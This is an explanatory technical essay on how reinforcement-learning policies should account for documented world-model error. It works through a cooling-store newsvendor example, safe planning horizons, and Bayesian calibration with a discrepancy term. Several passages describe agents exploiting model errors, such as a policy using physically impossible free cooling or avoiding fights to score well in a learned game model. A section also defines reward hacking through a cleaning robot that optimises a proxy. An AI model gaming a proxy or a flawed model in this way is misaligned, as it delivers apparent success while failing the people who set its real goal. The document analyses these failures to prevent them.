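# How much uncertainty a learned policy should carry when its world model is known to be wrong

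## Acting on a model that is known to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from rewards how to act. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. Practice on real equipment is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often have the agent learn or plan with a world model, which is anything that predicts what follows from an action. World models are wrong in places, and their builders often know where because they have compared predictions with what happened and kept the results. This record is the model's documented error, and how a policy should use it is an open problem in several fields.

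Robust reinforcement learning plans for the worst plausible model. Bayesian reinforcement learning averages over the plausible models, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Weather centres run many forecasts side by side and adjust the spread among the forecasts to match the size of their errors.

### An agent and its model

In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained an agent to run the cooling plant of a simulated office building under Brisbane weather. The plant includes a 400 m³ tank of chilled water that can store 3.4 MWh of cooling, and once an hour the agent sets how fast the tank charges or discharges. Electricity costs 0.08 Australian dollars per kWh from 11:00 to 16:00, 0.48 from 16:00 to 21:00 and 0.26 at all other times, so chilling water around midday and using it later saves money.

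The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts in the notation of Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The state *s* is the situation at a given moment, here how full the tank is, the hour, the weather and the building's load. The action *a* is the charging rate. The transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward r(s, a) scores the step. Zhao and colleagues used the electricity cost that a reference controller would have incurred in the same hour minus the actual cost, because most of the bill lies outside the agent's influence. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

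The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted reward it can expect,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this sum cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). That quantity is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or about four days for an agent that acts hourly.

To find the best policy, an agent can compute the value Q(s, a) of taking each action now and acting optimally afterwards:

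Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′ and the expectation over next states drawn from P. Nobody has the true P for a building or a robot. The world model supplies a substitute, and everything the agent computes about the future passes through it. In the usual recipe, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the agent estimates a model and then plans by "treating the learned model as if it were accurate". With a documented error in hand, that pretence is a choice.

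### Simulators, learned models and forecasts

Zhao and colleagues' plant is a hand-built simulator whose equations for chillers, pumps and tank come from a library in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. The agent cut the weekly cost by 7.8% compared with a plant without storage, although a second training run with a different random seed saved only 4.0%. A schedule computed with perfect foresight saved 17.4%. The agent also had perfect forecasts, which no real building has. Wherever the model contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the agent quickly found and used it. This is model exploitation: a policy scores better in the model and worse in reality because it relies on the model's errors. Even small errors can matter when the gains are small. In a companion task, setting the chilled-water temperature, the agent saved 0.18%, while two ways of computing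 the same model differed by 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the ranking of controllers that close together.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent whose world model is a neural network that learned its dynamics from 2,541 hours of recorded play. The policy then improved entirely by practice inside that network, with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or some 17 seconds of play. In the real game, the agent obtained diamonds, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. The model had documented errors. A person playing inside it could not complete 2 of 16 set tasks, items in the inventory sometimes changed over time, and scenes stayed consistent for only 9.6 seconds.

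Such errors can be biased in one direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared robot world models with a reference simulator and found that the baseline models often rendered failed grasps as successes. A line fitted to their predictions gives a success rate of about 9% where the true rate is zero. Across 24 combinations of task, setting and policy, the average error in predicted success rate was 12.92 percentage points, which the paper's new model reduced to 7.08.

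Forecasts differ from both in that the agent's actions do not alter what they predict. A controller that uses a weather forecast combines it with known costs to work out what each action would lead to. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes a list of faults in its machine-learned forecasting system, AIFS, titled *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. The system underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones. An earlier version also forecast rain day after day at certain fixed points, one of them in the English Fens, under weather patterns that could not have caused it. The excess was commonly 1 or 2 mm a day and occasionally as much as 25 mm. ECMWF traced the fault to training that overemphasised soil moisture and released a corrected version in July 2025. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, which covers the version that issues many forecasts at once,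 reports that the spread among those forecasts is on average too wide for their error.

Some of these records are more useful to a policy than others. If a record gives the size and direction of an error, such as an average shortfall in wind speed, the policy can correct for it. A warning such as "Inventory items sometimes change" needs further measurement to produce a number that a policy could use.

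### What more data can and cannot remove

Part of the uncertainty in any prediction is aleatoric: randomness in the system itself, which more data does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with a standard identity. Let θ stand for the model's unknown parameters and y for the outcome. Then

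variance of y = average over θ of (variance of y given θ) + variance over θ of (mean of y given θ).

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if θ were known exactly. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks towards zero as data accumulate if the model is correct. The boundary between them depends partly on the model. A die roll is random to anyone who does not track the die's motion, and demand for cooling appears noisier in a model that omits outdoor temperature.

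A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the real system. Haußmann and colleagues class misspecification as a systematic form of epistemic uncertainty because a better model would reduce it. But someone building a policy needs to know which remedy to use, so it is clearer to reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data of the same kind can reduce.

Suppose an engineer estimates a forecast's average miss from n independent days, and the miss varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the estimated average is 10/√n, which is 2 after 25 days, 1 after 100, and 0.1 after 10,000. This epistemic uncertainty shrinks toward zero with more data, but the next day's miss still varies with a standard deviation of 10. Now suppose the forecast misses by more on hot days, but the engineer's model allows only one average for all days. The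 standard error still shrinks as data accumulate, but the estimate converges on a figure that is too low for hot days and too high for mild ones.

Jewson (2026) reviews the general result in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. The posterior is the probability distribution over parameter values given the data. When the model is misspecified, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, and it centres on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth, as judged by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Those predictions may still be far from the truth. The posterior's intervals no longer cover the target at their stated rate, even when the target is only that closest value.

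Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When precision exceeds fidelity*, estimated a black hole's mass from between 100,000 and 1.6 million measurements, using five models of how the surrounding stars are distributed. The models' estimates differed by 2 to 20 times their statistical uncertainty. At the extreme, each model's uncertainty was about 1%, while the spread between models was about 20%. All five also used the same simplified description of the galaxy's gas. In the lower-resolution data, the three most flexible models compensated for the resulting error by changing their estimates of the stars' mass, which improved the fit but made their estimates of the black hole's mass too high. So a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will be right about the quantity a decision depends on.

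### A cooling store with a biased forecast

A designer who has a record of the model's errors must decide which parts of the record to give the policy and how the policy's actions should change in response. A problem small enough to work out by hand illustrates both choices.

An operator must fill a cooling store tonight to meet tomorrow's demand, which is forecast to be 100 kWh. Each kWh short costs 9, each surplus kWh costs 1, and nothing carries over to the day after. In the past, demand exceeded the forecast by 8 kWh on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kWh. Real buildings face a larger version of this problem. *A novel approach of day-ahead cooling load prediction and optimal control* (2025) uses predicted load to schedule the release of stored ice through the day, but leaves how much ice to make overnight to further work.

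Operations researchers know the task as the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. Consider adding one more small unit to a fill of q. With probability 1 − F(q) demand exceeds q and the extra unit saves 9; with probability F(q) it is left over and costs 1. Adding is worthwhile as long as

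9 × (1 − F(q)) > 1 × F(q),

which holds until F(q) reaches 0.9. The best fill is therefore the 90th percentile of demand. For a shortage cost c_u and a surplus cost c_o, the same argument gives the percentile c_u/(c_o + c_u), which Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, call the critical fractile. Equal costs would make it the median.

If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 108 and standard deviation 10, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, at 120.8 kWh. The table compares that fill with the fills an operator would choose using less of the record.

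| What the operator uses | Fill (kWh) | Days short | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 100 | 79% | 84 |
| Forecast and bias | 108 | 50% | 40 |
| Forecast and spread, no bias | 112.8 | 32% | 25 |
| Forecast, bias and spread | 120.8 | 10% | 18 |

Ordering exactly the predicted amount, as in the first row, is common practice in research as well as in cellars. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inventory forecasting, scores forecasts this way. Correcting the bias halves the cost but still leaves the store short on about half of days. With costs this lopsided, knowing the spread is worth more than knowing the bias, which is easy to miss if "fixing the model" means only removing its average error. The remaining cost of 18 comes from day-to-day scatter. A longer record would not lower it, but a forecast that explained some of the scatter would.

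All of this assumes that the operator measured total demand, including the part the store failed to meet. Kumar and Mouchtaki study what happens when only sales are recorded, so the data don't show how much more customers wanted on days that sold out. An operator who always filled to 100 kWh and logged only the cooling delivered would find an average of 98.8 kWh and conclude that the forecast was slightly too high. A few deliberately larger fills help a great deal. In one of the paper's settings with 50 observations, making five of them at a stock level high enough to reveal the full demand cut the worst-case excess cost of a standard method by about 61%.

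A planner that treated the forecast as exact would also fill to 100, but would compute an expected cost of zero. The actual average cost is 84, and further planning with the same forecast would not reveal the difference.

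## How optimisation finds a model's errors, and how far ahead it is safe to plan

An operator who fills the cooling store according to the forecast makes one decision based on one wrong number. An agent that learns in a world model tries thousands of policies there and keeps the one that scores best, so the model's errors affect which policy it keeps. The further ahead the agent plans, the more those errors can distort the scores.

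### Why the search favours overrated policies

Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the model misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected error is 0 for a policy chosen at random, but about +2.5 for the policy with the highest score. With 10,000 policies, the expected error of the highest-scoring one rises to about +3.9. A wider search therefore selects a more overrated policy on average, even though the model is the same.

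Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse (*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). It can occur even with no noise and unlimited data, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows with an example. The true benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks just short of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak lies at 99% of the maximum dose, the line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the peak and the real one is zero. A second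 line fitted to fresh data would be identical, so checking the choice against it would not help.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. Using a standard method, they still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

In a task with many steps, the policy also changes which situations come up. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) bounds the resulting loss by multiplying the model's average error on its training data by a mismatch factor. To find the factor, divide how often the policy takes each action in each situation by how often that combination appears in the data, then take the largest ratio. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, the factor is at least 100. Large factors are likely in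 practice because the model may greatly overestimate rewards where data are scarce, and optimisation then favours policies that go there. One common remedy is to penalise the policy for entering regions where the model is uncertain.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, saw this happen in a computer game with two teams of five heroes. An early version of the learned model predicted the right rate of defensive towers falling in the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times the real number in games played by the final policy. In two training runs, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Reward inside the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23). The model gave too much credit for experience gathered safely and the reward penalised deaths, so the policy could score well in the model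 by avoiding fights, even though this lost real games. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a similar result from a reproduction in robot learning, where two rounds of policy improvement with a world model lowered the success rate from 59% to 46% and then to 14%.

### When the model and reality rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. Write J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when T supplies the transition probabilities. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

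J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is reality and T′ is the world model, then π is the better policy in reality, but π′ is better in the model. The cooling store is an example. A planner that trusts the forecast prefers a fill of 100 kWh to one of 120.8 kWh, because the larger fill would leave a surplus if demand exactly matched the forecast. In reality, the larger fill is much cheaper.

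The definition requires two models and a set of policies, but not an agent. An exploitable pair of policies does harm only if a search selects the wrong one.

The paper's main theorem is that every pair of models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless the pair is trivial or equivalent. A pair is trivial if at least one model gives every policy the same value, and equivalent if both models put all policies in the same order. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set.

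The proof compares the gradients of two functions of the policy, its value in reality and its value in the model. Each gradient gives the direction in which that value rises fastest. If the two directions differ at some policy, a small step exists that raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies on either side of that point are an inverted pair. An open subset can avoid inverted pairs only if the directions agree at every point in it. But each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small region forces agreement everywhere. The two values then rise and fall together across all policies, so the ranking of policies is the same in both, which is the equivalent case already set aside.

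Training for longer does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds within the set of nearly optimal policies and within the set of nearly deterministic ones. The theorem does not apply when the agent's policy is a neural network with fewer adjustable weights than the full list has free probabilities, because the policies such a network can represent contain no open subset.

The theorem gives no lower limit on the size of the inversions, which may be far too small to matter. The paper includes two three-state examples in which no policy can be worth more than 10. The largest inversion is 4.35 in the first and 0.66 in the second, although the second model's worst transition error is larger. Both models came from a computer search for exploitable cases, so they are weak evidence of what is typical.

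### The parallel with reward hacking

Reward hacking is the same kind of failure, but the error is in the reward. The designer writes down a proxy for what they want, and the agent improves the proxy at the expense of the real goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

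Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies, only trivial or equivalent pairs of reward functions are unhackable. The exploitation theorem includes this result as a special case, but the original proof doesn't extend to world models, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, which enter the calculation again at every step.

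For a finite set of policies, every reward function has, with mild exceptions, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample, however, is a set of three policies that rank in the same order under every transition model, so there is no difference in ranking to exploit. Whether simple conditions can make a finite set safe remains an open question.

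Both definitions are strict, since one tiny reversal is enough to fail them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test for rewards. A proxy fails if it tracks the true reward under some base policy but stops tracking it under optimisation, leaving the agent worse off than the base policy. For a cooling plant, the equivalent test would be whether the learned policy does worse than the controller already installed, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

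### How errors compound

When a world model predicts several steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so a small early error shifts every later prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may then assign high value to plans that could never succeed. *WoVR* (2026) describes robot models whose accumulated errors produce false signals of success. To reduce this, it starts imagined practice close to the decisive moments of a task, so that less error builds up before them.

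The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts a ceiling on the damage. It needs a measure of one-step error. For a given state and action, the total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's prediction into the true distribution. If a model gives a grasp a 90% chance of success and the true chance is 80%, the distance is 0.1. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, the value of any policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

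γδ/(1−γ)².

At each step, the model can put a share δ of the probability on the wrong state, and a wrong state can reduce later reward by up to 1/(1−γ). These errors can recur over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, so the total loss can scale with δ/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the bound is 99. No value can exceed 100, so it is almost useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the reason. The old proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, including probability that has already gone astray, and the total soon exceeds 100%. They tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead, which after t steps is at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Writing h for the effective horizon, the largest possible error becomes

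B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ),

or about 50 in the same example. A two-state system reaches this limit exactly. In reality the agent stays in a state that pays 1 per step forever, while in the model it falls with probability δ per step into a state that pays nothing. No better bound is possible without knowing more about the system.

B bounds the difference between a single policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment. A policy optimised in the model can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to 2B, because the model may overestimate the first policy's value by B and underestimate the second's by B.

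Compounding model errors can make longer plans perform worse. In tests of *HaM-World* (2026), a planner that uses a learned model, returns on four control tasks were best with plans of 6 to 14 steps. With 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than with the usual 6-step plans. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on a swing-up task, probably because short plans and replanning from a real observation at every step limited the compounding. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that long imagined runs can still help agents that train on a large ensemble of models.

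### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the tight bound into a rule for how far ahead to plan. The rule ignores small inversions. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is inverted by more than ε in both models at once, where an ε of 1 is the most reward the agent can earn in one step. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so no such pair exists as long as B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives

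H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, no inversion can exceed ε, whatever the policies. With ε = 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 74 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 227 |

If ε stays fixed while the total reward at stake grows with the horizon, a model ten times more accurate allows a horizon about three times as long. If a designer instead accepts inversions of up to 10% of the largest possible value, the condition becomes (h−1)δ ≤ 1/9. This allows 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 at δ = 0.001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

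By either standard, working systems plan well beyond the safe horizon. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, had an effective horizon of about 333 steps. A guarantee at that horizon would require a worst-case error below 1 in 110,000 with ε = 1, or below 1 in about 3,000 with the 10% tolerance. The model's documented errors make it unlikely that it met either limit, yet the policy trained in it found diamonds in the real game, so losing the guarantee does not make failure certain.

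δ grows quickly in the cooling store example. Suppose the operator knows that demand scatters by 10 kWh around its mean but ignores the 8 kWh bias. The predicted and true distributions then differ by a total variation distance of 0.31. Planning across days would make sense if surplus cooling carried over. In that case, with ε = 1 and daily costs rescaled to between 0 and 1, the formula would guarantee a planning horizon of less than three days.

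### Why δ is hard to use

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, but temperatures and joint angles vary continuously, and total variation works badly for continuous quantities. If a model predicts one exact position for a robot arm and the arm ends up a tenth of a millimetre away, the predicted and actual outcomes do not overlap, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. Bounds based on distance avoid this problem but need other assumptions. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves such a bound for deterministic systems when γL(1+K) < 1. Here L limits how much a small difference in state or action can grow in one step, and K limits how sharply the policy reacts to the state. If L and K are both 1, γ must be below 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of under two steps.

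We cannot measure δ from a test set either. It is a maximum over all states and actions, including those no one has tried, and it compares whole distributions, whereas the data contain only single outcomes. The average error is a poor guide to δ. A model that is perfect in 99.9% of recorded situations and completely wrong in the rest has an average error of 0.001 but a δ of 1. Using the average in the formula gives a safe horizon of 33 steps, when the correct figure is 2.

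Choosing a world model by its average accuracy can lead to worse planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of one world model on a task with distant goals, and the version with the lowest one-step error planned worst. The three also differed in how much history they took as input, so accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

A more useful measure would count the model's errors in the situations the policy will reach. *Memphis* (2026), a case study in building a simulated task for AI agents, derives a simulation lemma that weights each error by how often the agent reaches it. The paper does not estimate the individual errors, so it gives no numerical value for the bound. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose searching for the policy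 whose value differs most between model and reality. They prove that this search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with an estimate of the model's one-step error as the reward. When new data were collected where the search led, prediction error in the regions that mattered fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

### Planning less far when data are scarce

A designer who cannot measure δ can still shorten the horizon and see whether the policy improves. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separated the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses. They found that a planner with little data often does better with a discount factor smaller than the task's, which shortens its horizon.

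Their explanation is overfitting. With γ = 0 the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the transition model cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies are optimal for some transition model. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, and a planner with more candidates has more chances to fit the noise in its data. The bound on the planner's loss has two parts. The first is the reward it ignores by looking less far ahead, which shrinks as the horizon grows. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with at least the square of the horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

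Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random decision problems of that size, each with a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed at or below about 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of under three steps.

To choose the factor, they fitted one model to part of the data, planned in it, and scored the resulting policy in a second model fitted to the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every sample size. The method suits errors that come from scarce data, because those differ between the two models. Under misspecification, both models can share the same error, like the two identical lines in the dose example, and a policy that exploits the error will then score well in the second model too.

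A short horizon can also make an agent pass up worthwhile savings. In the Brisbane cooling plant, charging the tank at 11:00 costs 0.08 dollars in electricity and saves 0.48 dollars at 20:00. An agent with an effective horizon of 11 hours discounts that saving to 0.20 dollars, so it charges the tank. With a horizon of 3 hours, it discounts the saving to about 0.01 dollars and leaves the tank alone. It would be giving up the saving needlessly if the model were accurate around midday and poor only on, say, unusually humid nights. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore sets a separate planning horizon for each state, based on a learned estimate of how much error accumulates around it.

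## Measuring the model's error before training on it

No test set can reveal a model's worst one-step error, but a designer can still find out how the model usually errs, in which direction and in which situations. That takes an audit of its past predictions:

1. Collect predictions and outcomes that played no part in fitting the model.
2. Estimate the errors for each kind of situation and each lead time, which is how far ahead a prediction reaches.
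3. Check whether errors persist from one day to the next.
4. Decide which errors to correct and which to pass to the policy as uncertainty.

### Collecting predictions and outcomes

Errors on the data used to fit a model are misleadingly small because fitting minimises them. Setting aside random days for testing does not always solve this. If demand runs above the forecast for a whole humid fortnight, a random split puts some of those days in the fitting data and their neighbours in the test, so the model looks more accurate than it will be in the next humid spell. Setting aside whole weeks or months gives a fairer test.

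Each forecast should be recorded as issued, with its lead time and the version of the model that produced it. The version matters because corrections to a model can make its old errors out of date. For example, after ECMWF corrected the false rain in its AIFS system, the old rain errors no longer described the current version. Outcomes need similar care, because the logged cooling delivered is less than demand on every day the store runs out.

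A simulator's predictions can also be wrong because its inputs were wrong. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a talk on uncertainty quantification, O'Hagan (2016) separates input uncertainty from structural uncertainty, which comes from wrong or incomplete science and from faults in the program. A building engineer can tell them apart by simulating the same past days twice, once with the weather forecast issued at the time and once with the weather that occurred. Any error left in the second run comes from the simulator or its settings, and a policy that will run on forecasts faces that error as well as the error in the forecasts.

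### Errors by situation and lead time

The decision determines which features of the error matter most. The best fill for the cooling store is the 90th percentile of demand, so the operator needs to estimate the upper tail of the error as well as its average. Estimating the tail takes more data. With 100 independent days and normally distributed errors, the standard error of the average miss is 1 kWh. It is about 1.7 kWh for a 90th percentile read directly from the data, and about 3.7 kWh for a 99th percentile. On average only one day in 100 lies beyond the 99th percentile, so any estimate of it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

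A single average can also hide large differences between situations. Suppose a quarter of the days are hot, and demand exceeds the forecast by an average of 20 kWh on those days and 4 kWh on the others. Within each group, the errors have a standard deviation of 7.2 kWh. Across all days, the average miss is still 8 kWh and the standard deviation 10 kWh, as before. A fill of 120.8 kWh would leave the store short on 45% of hot days and only 1% of mild ones. Filling to 129.2 kWh before hot days and 113.2 kWh before mild ones cuts the average daily cost from about 19 to 13. The operator can do this without a new model, using only a record sorted by temperature and a forecast of which days will be hot.

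A designer needs the same estimates at every lead time the policy relies on. For a learned world model, the designer can start from a recorded state, feed in the recorded actions, and compare the model's predictions with what happened after 1, 5 and 20 steps. One-step errors are a poor substitute because they may cancel or grow over multiple steps. If the model produces an ensemble, the designer should also check whether its spread matches its error, as weather centres routinely do.

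### Errors that persist

Suppose each day's error has a correlation of 0.6 with the next day's, 0.6² with the error two days later, 0.6³ with the error three days later, and so on. A hundred such days give an estimate of the average error that is only as precise as one from 25 independent days, so the estimate's standard error is 2 kWh rather than 1 kWh.

Persistence also makes errors partly predictable. If yesterday's demand exceeded the forecast by more than usual, today's probably will too. An operator who adds 60% of the difference between yesterday's error and the average error reduces the standard deviation of the remaining error from 10 to 8 kWh, and the average daily cost from 18 to 14.

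An agent that plans several days ahead can perform badly if its simulator leaves out the persistence of errors from day to day. The total error over a week has a standard deviation of 26 kWh if daily errors are independent, but 46 kWh if the correlation between consecutive days is 0.6. A simulator that draws an independent error each day therefore trains the agent on weeks whose total errors vary too little, even if the spread for each single day is right.

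### What to correct and what to carry

Correcting a bias removes its square from the average squared error and adds the square of the estimate's standard error. For the cooling store, with 100 independent days, the correction removes 64 and adds 1. Separate corrections are harder to justify when the records are finely divided. If an operator sorts the 100 days into 20 categories of five, each category's average has a standard error of about 4.5 kWh. For a category whose true bias differs from the overall figure by 2 kWh, the overall correction would then give a lower average squared error than the category's own.

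The policy should carry whatever uncertainty the operator still has when filling the store, which includes day-to-day scatter and any doubt about the correction. The doubt about the correction is often small compared with the scatter. If the correction has a standard error of 2 kWh and the scatter has a standard deviation of 10 kWh, the total standard deviation is √(10² + 2²) = 10.2 kWh, which raises the best fill by only a quarter of a kWh. Situations missing from the record are a bigger problem. The operator cannot learn from a hundred days of spring data how the forecast errs in a heatwave, and has to add information from outside the record.

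### The discrepancy term

Statisticians have a standard way of writing down a simulator's error. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, started from the usual practice of calibration, in which a modeller adjusts a simulator's parameters until its output fits the observations and then uses it to predict. They wanted predictions that allowed for all sources of uncertainty and also corrected the errors that remained at even the best-fitting parameters. One of their test cases was a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In its simplest form, the model is

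z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where z is an observation, η is the simulator, x is the known conditions and θ is the unknown parameters. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator at the true θ, and ε is noise. For the cooling store, η is the forecast and δ is the average miss, which may depend on temperature.

Nobody knows the function δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby conditions tend to have similar values. The data then narrow this distribution. Modellers still work this way. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) includes a discrepancy term for models that no choice of parameters can fix, and recommends leaving the term's shape unconstrained.

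Repeated measurements under the same conditions help separate δ from ε, because averaging them reduces the noise but leaves the discrepancy. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of formal assessment, part of a software manual, gives the example of a spot-welding study with 10 measurements at each of 12 settings, which should allow a fairly precise estimate of both. The noise can include both random variation in demand, which changes how much cooling the building needs, and meter error, which changes only the record. A policy should treat the two differently. If meter error with a standard deviation of 3 kWh accounts for part of the recorded scatter of 10 kWh, real demand has a standard deviation of about 9.5 kWh.

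### The simple machine

The discrepancy term has a weakness that shows up even in a model with one parameter. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, presents an example that he studied with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the model is

y = βx.

The parameter β is the machine's efficiency without friction, and its true value is 0.65. Friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the machine's real output is

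0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The loss is about 5% at x = 1 and 17% at x = 4. The table gives the estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets, when the straight line is fitted to noisy measurements and the discrepancy is ignored.

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
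| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate hardly changes as data accumulate but its stated uncertainty shrinks, so the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations away with 11 measurements and more than 6 away with 91. The only estimate close to 0.65, in the first column, is close by chance, since adding data moves it back towards 0.605.

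Adding a discrepancy term δ with a Gaussian process prior centred on zero makes the estimate of β much less certain, and more data no longer make the overconfidence worse. But the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. O'Hagan attributes this to the data being unable to separate β from δ. At x = 4 the real output is 2.17. A β of 0.65 predicts 2.60 and needs a discrepancy of −0.43, while a β of 0.5 predicts 2.00 and needs +0.17. The same adjustment is possible at every x, so both values can fit even perfect data exactly. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior, and a prior centred on zero favours values of β that require only small discrepancies.

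An engineer who understands friction can choose a better prior for δ. Friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort rises, so O'Hagan required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) studied the same machine again and found that the method performs well with this kind of prior, but cautioned that such precise conditions are hard to obtain. Its own method can use less precise knowledge. If the modeller assumes that the discrepancy averages zero between x = 0.2 and x = 4, unlimited data would give β = 0.574. Making this assumption only between x = 0.2 and x = 1, where friction is slight, would give β = 0.628.

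According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), every calibration method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy to estimate parameters accurately. An unconstrained δ can fit any error, but it can also absorb the effect of a wrong parameter.

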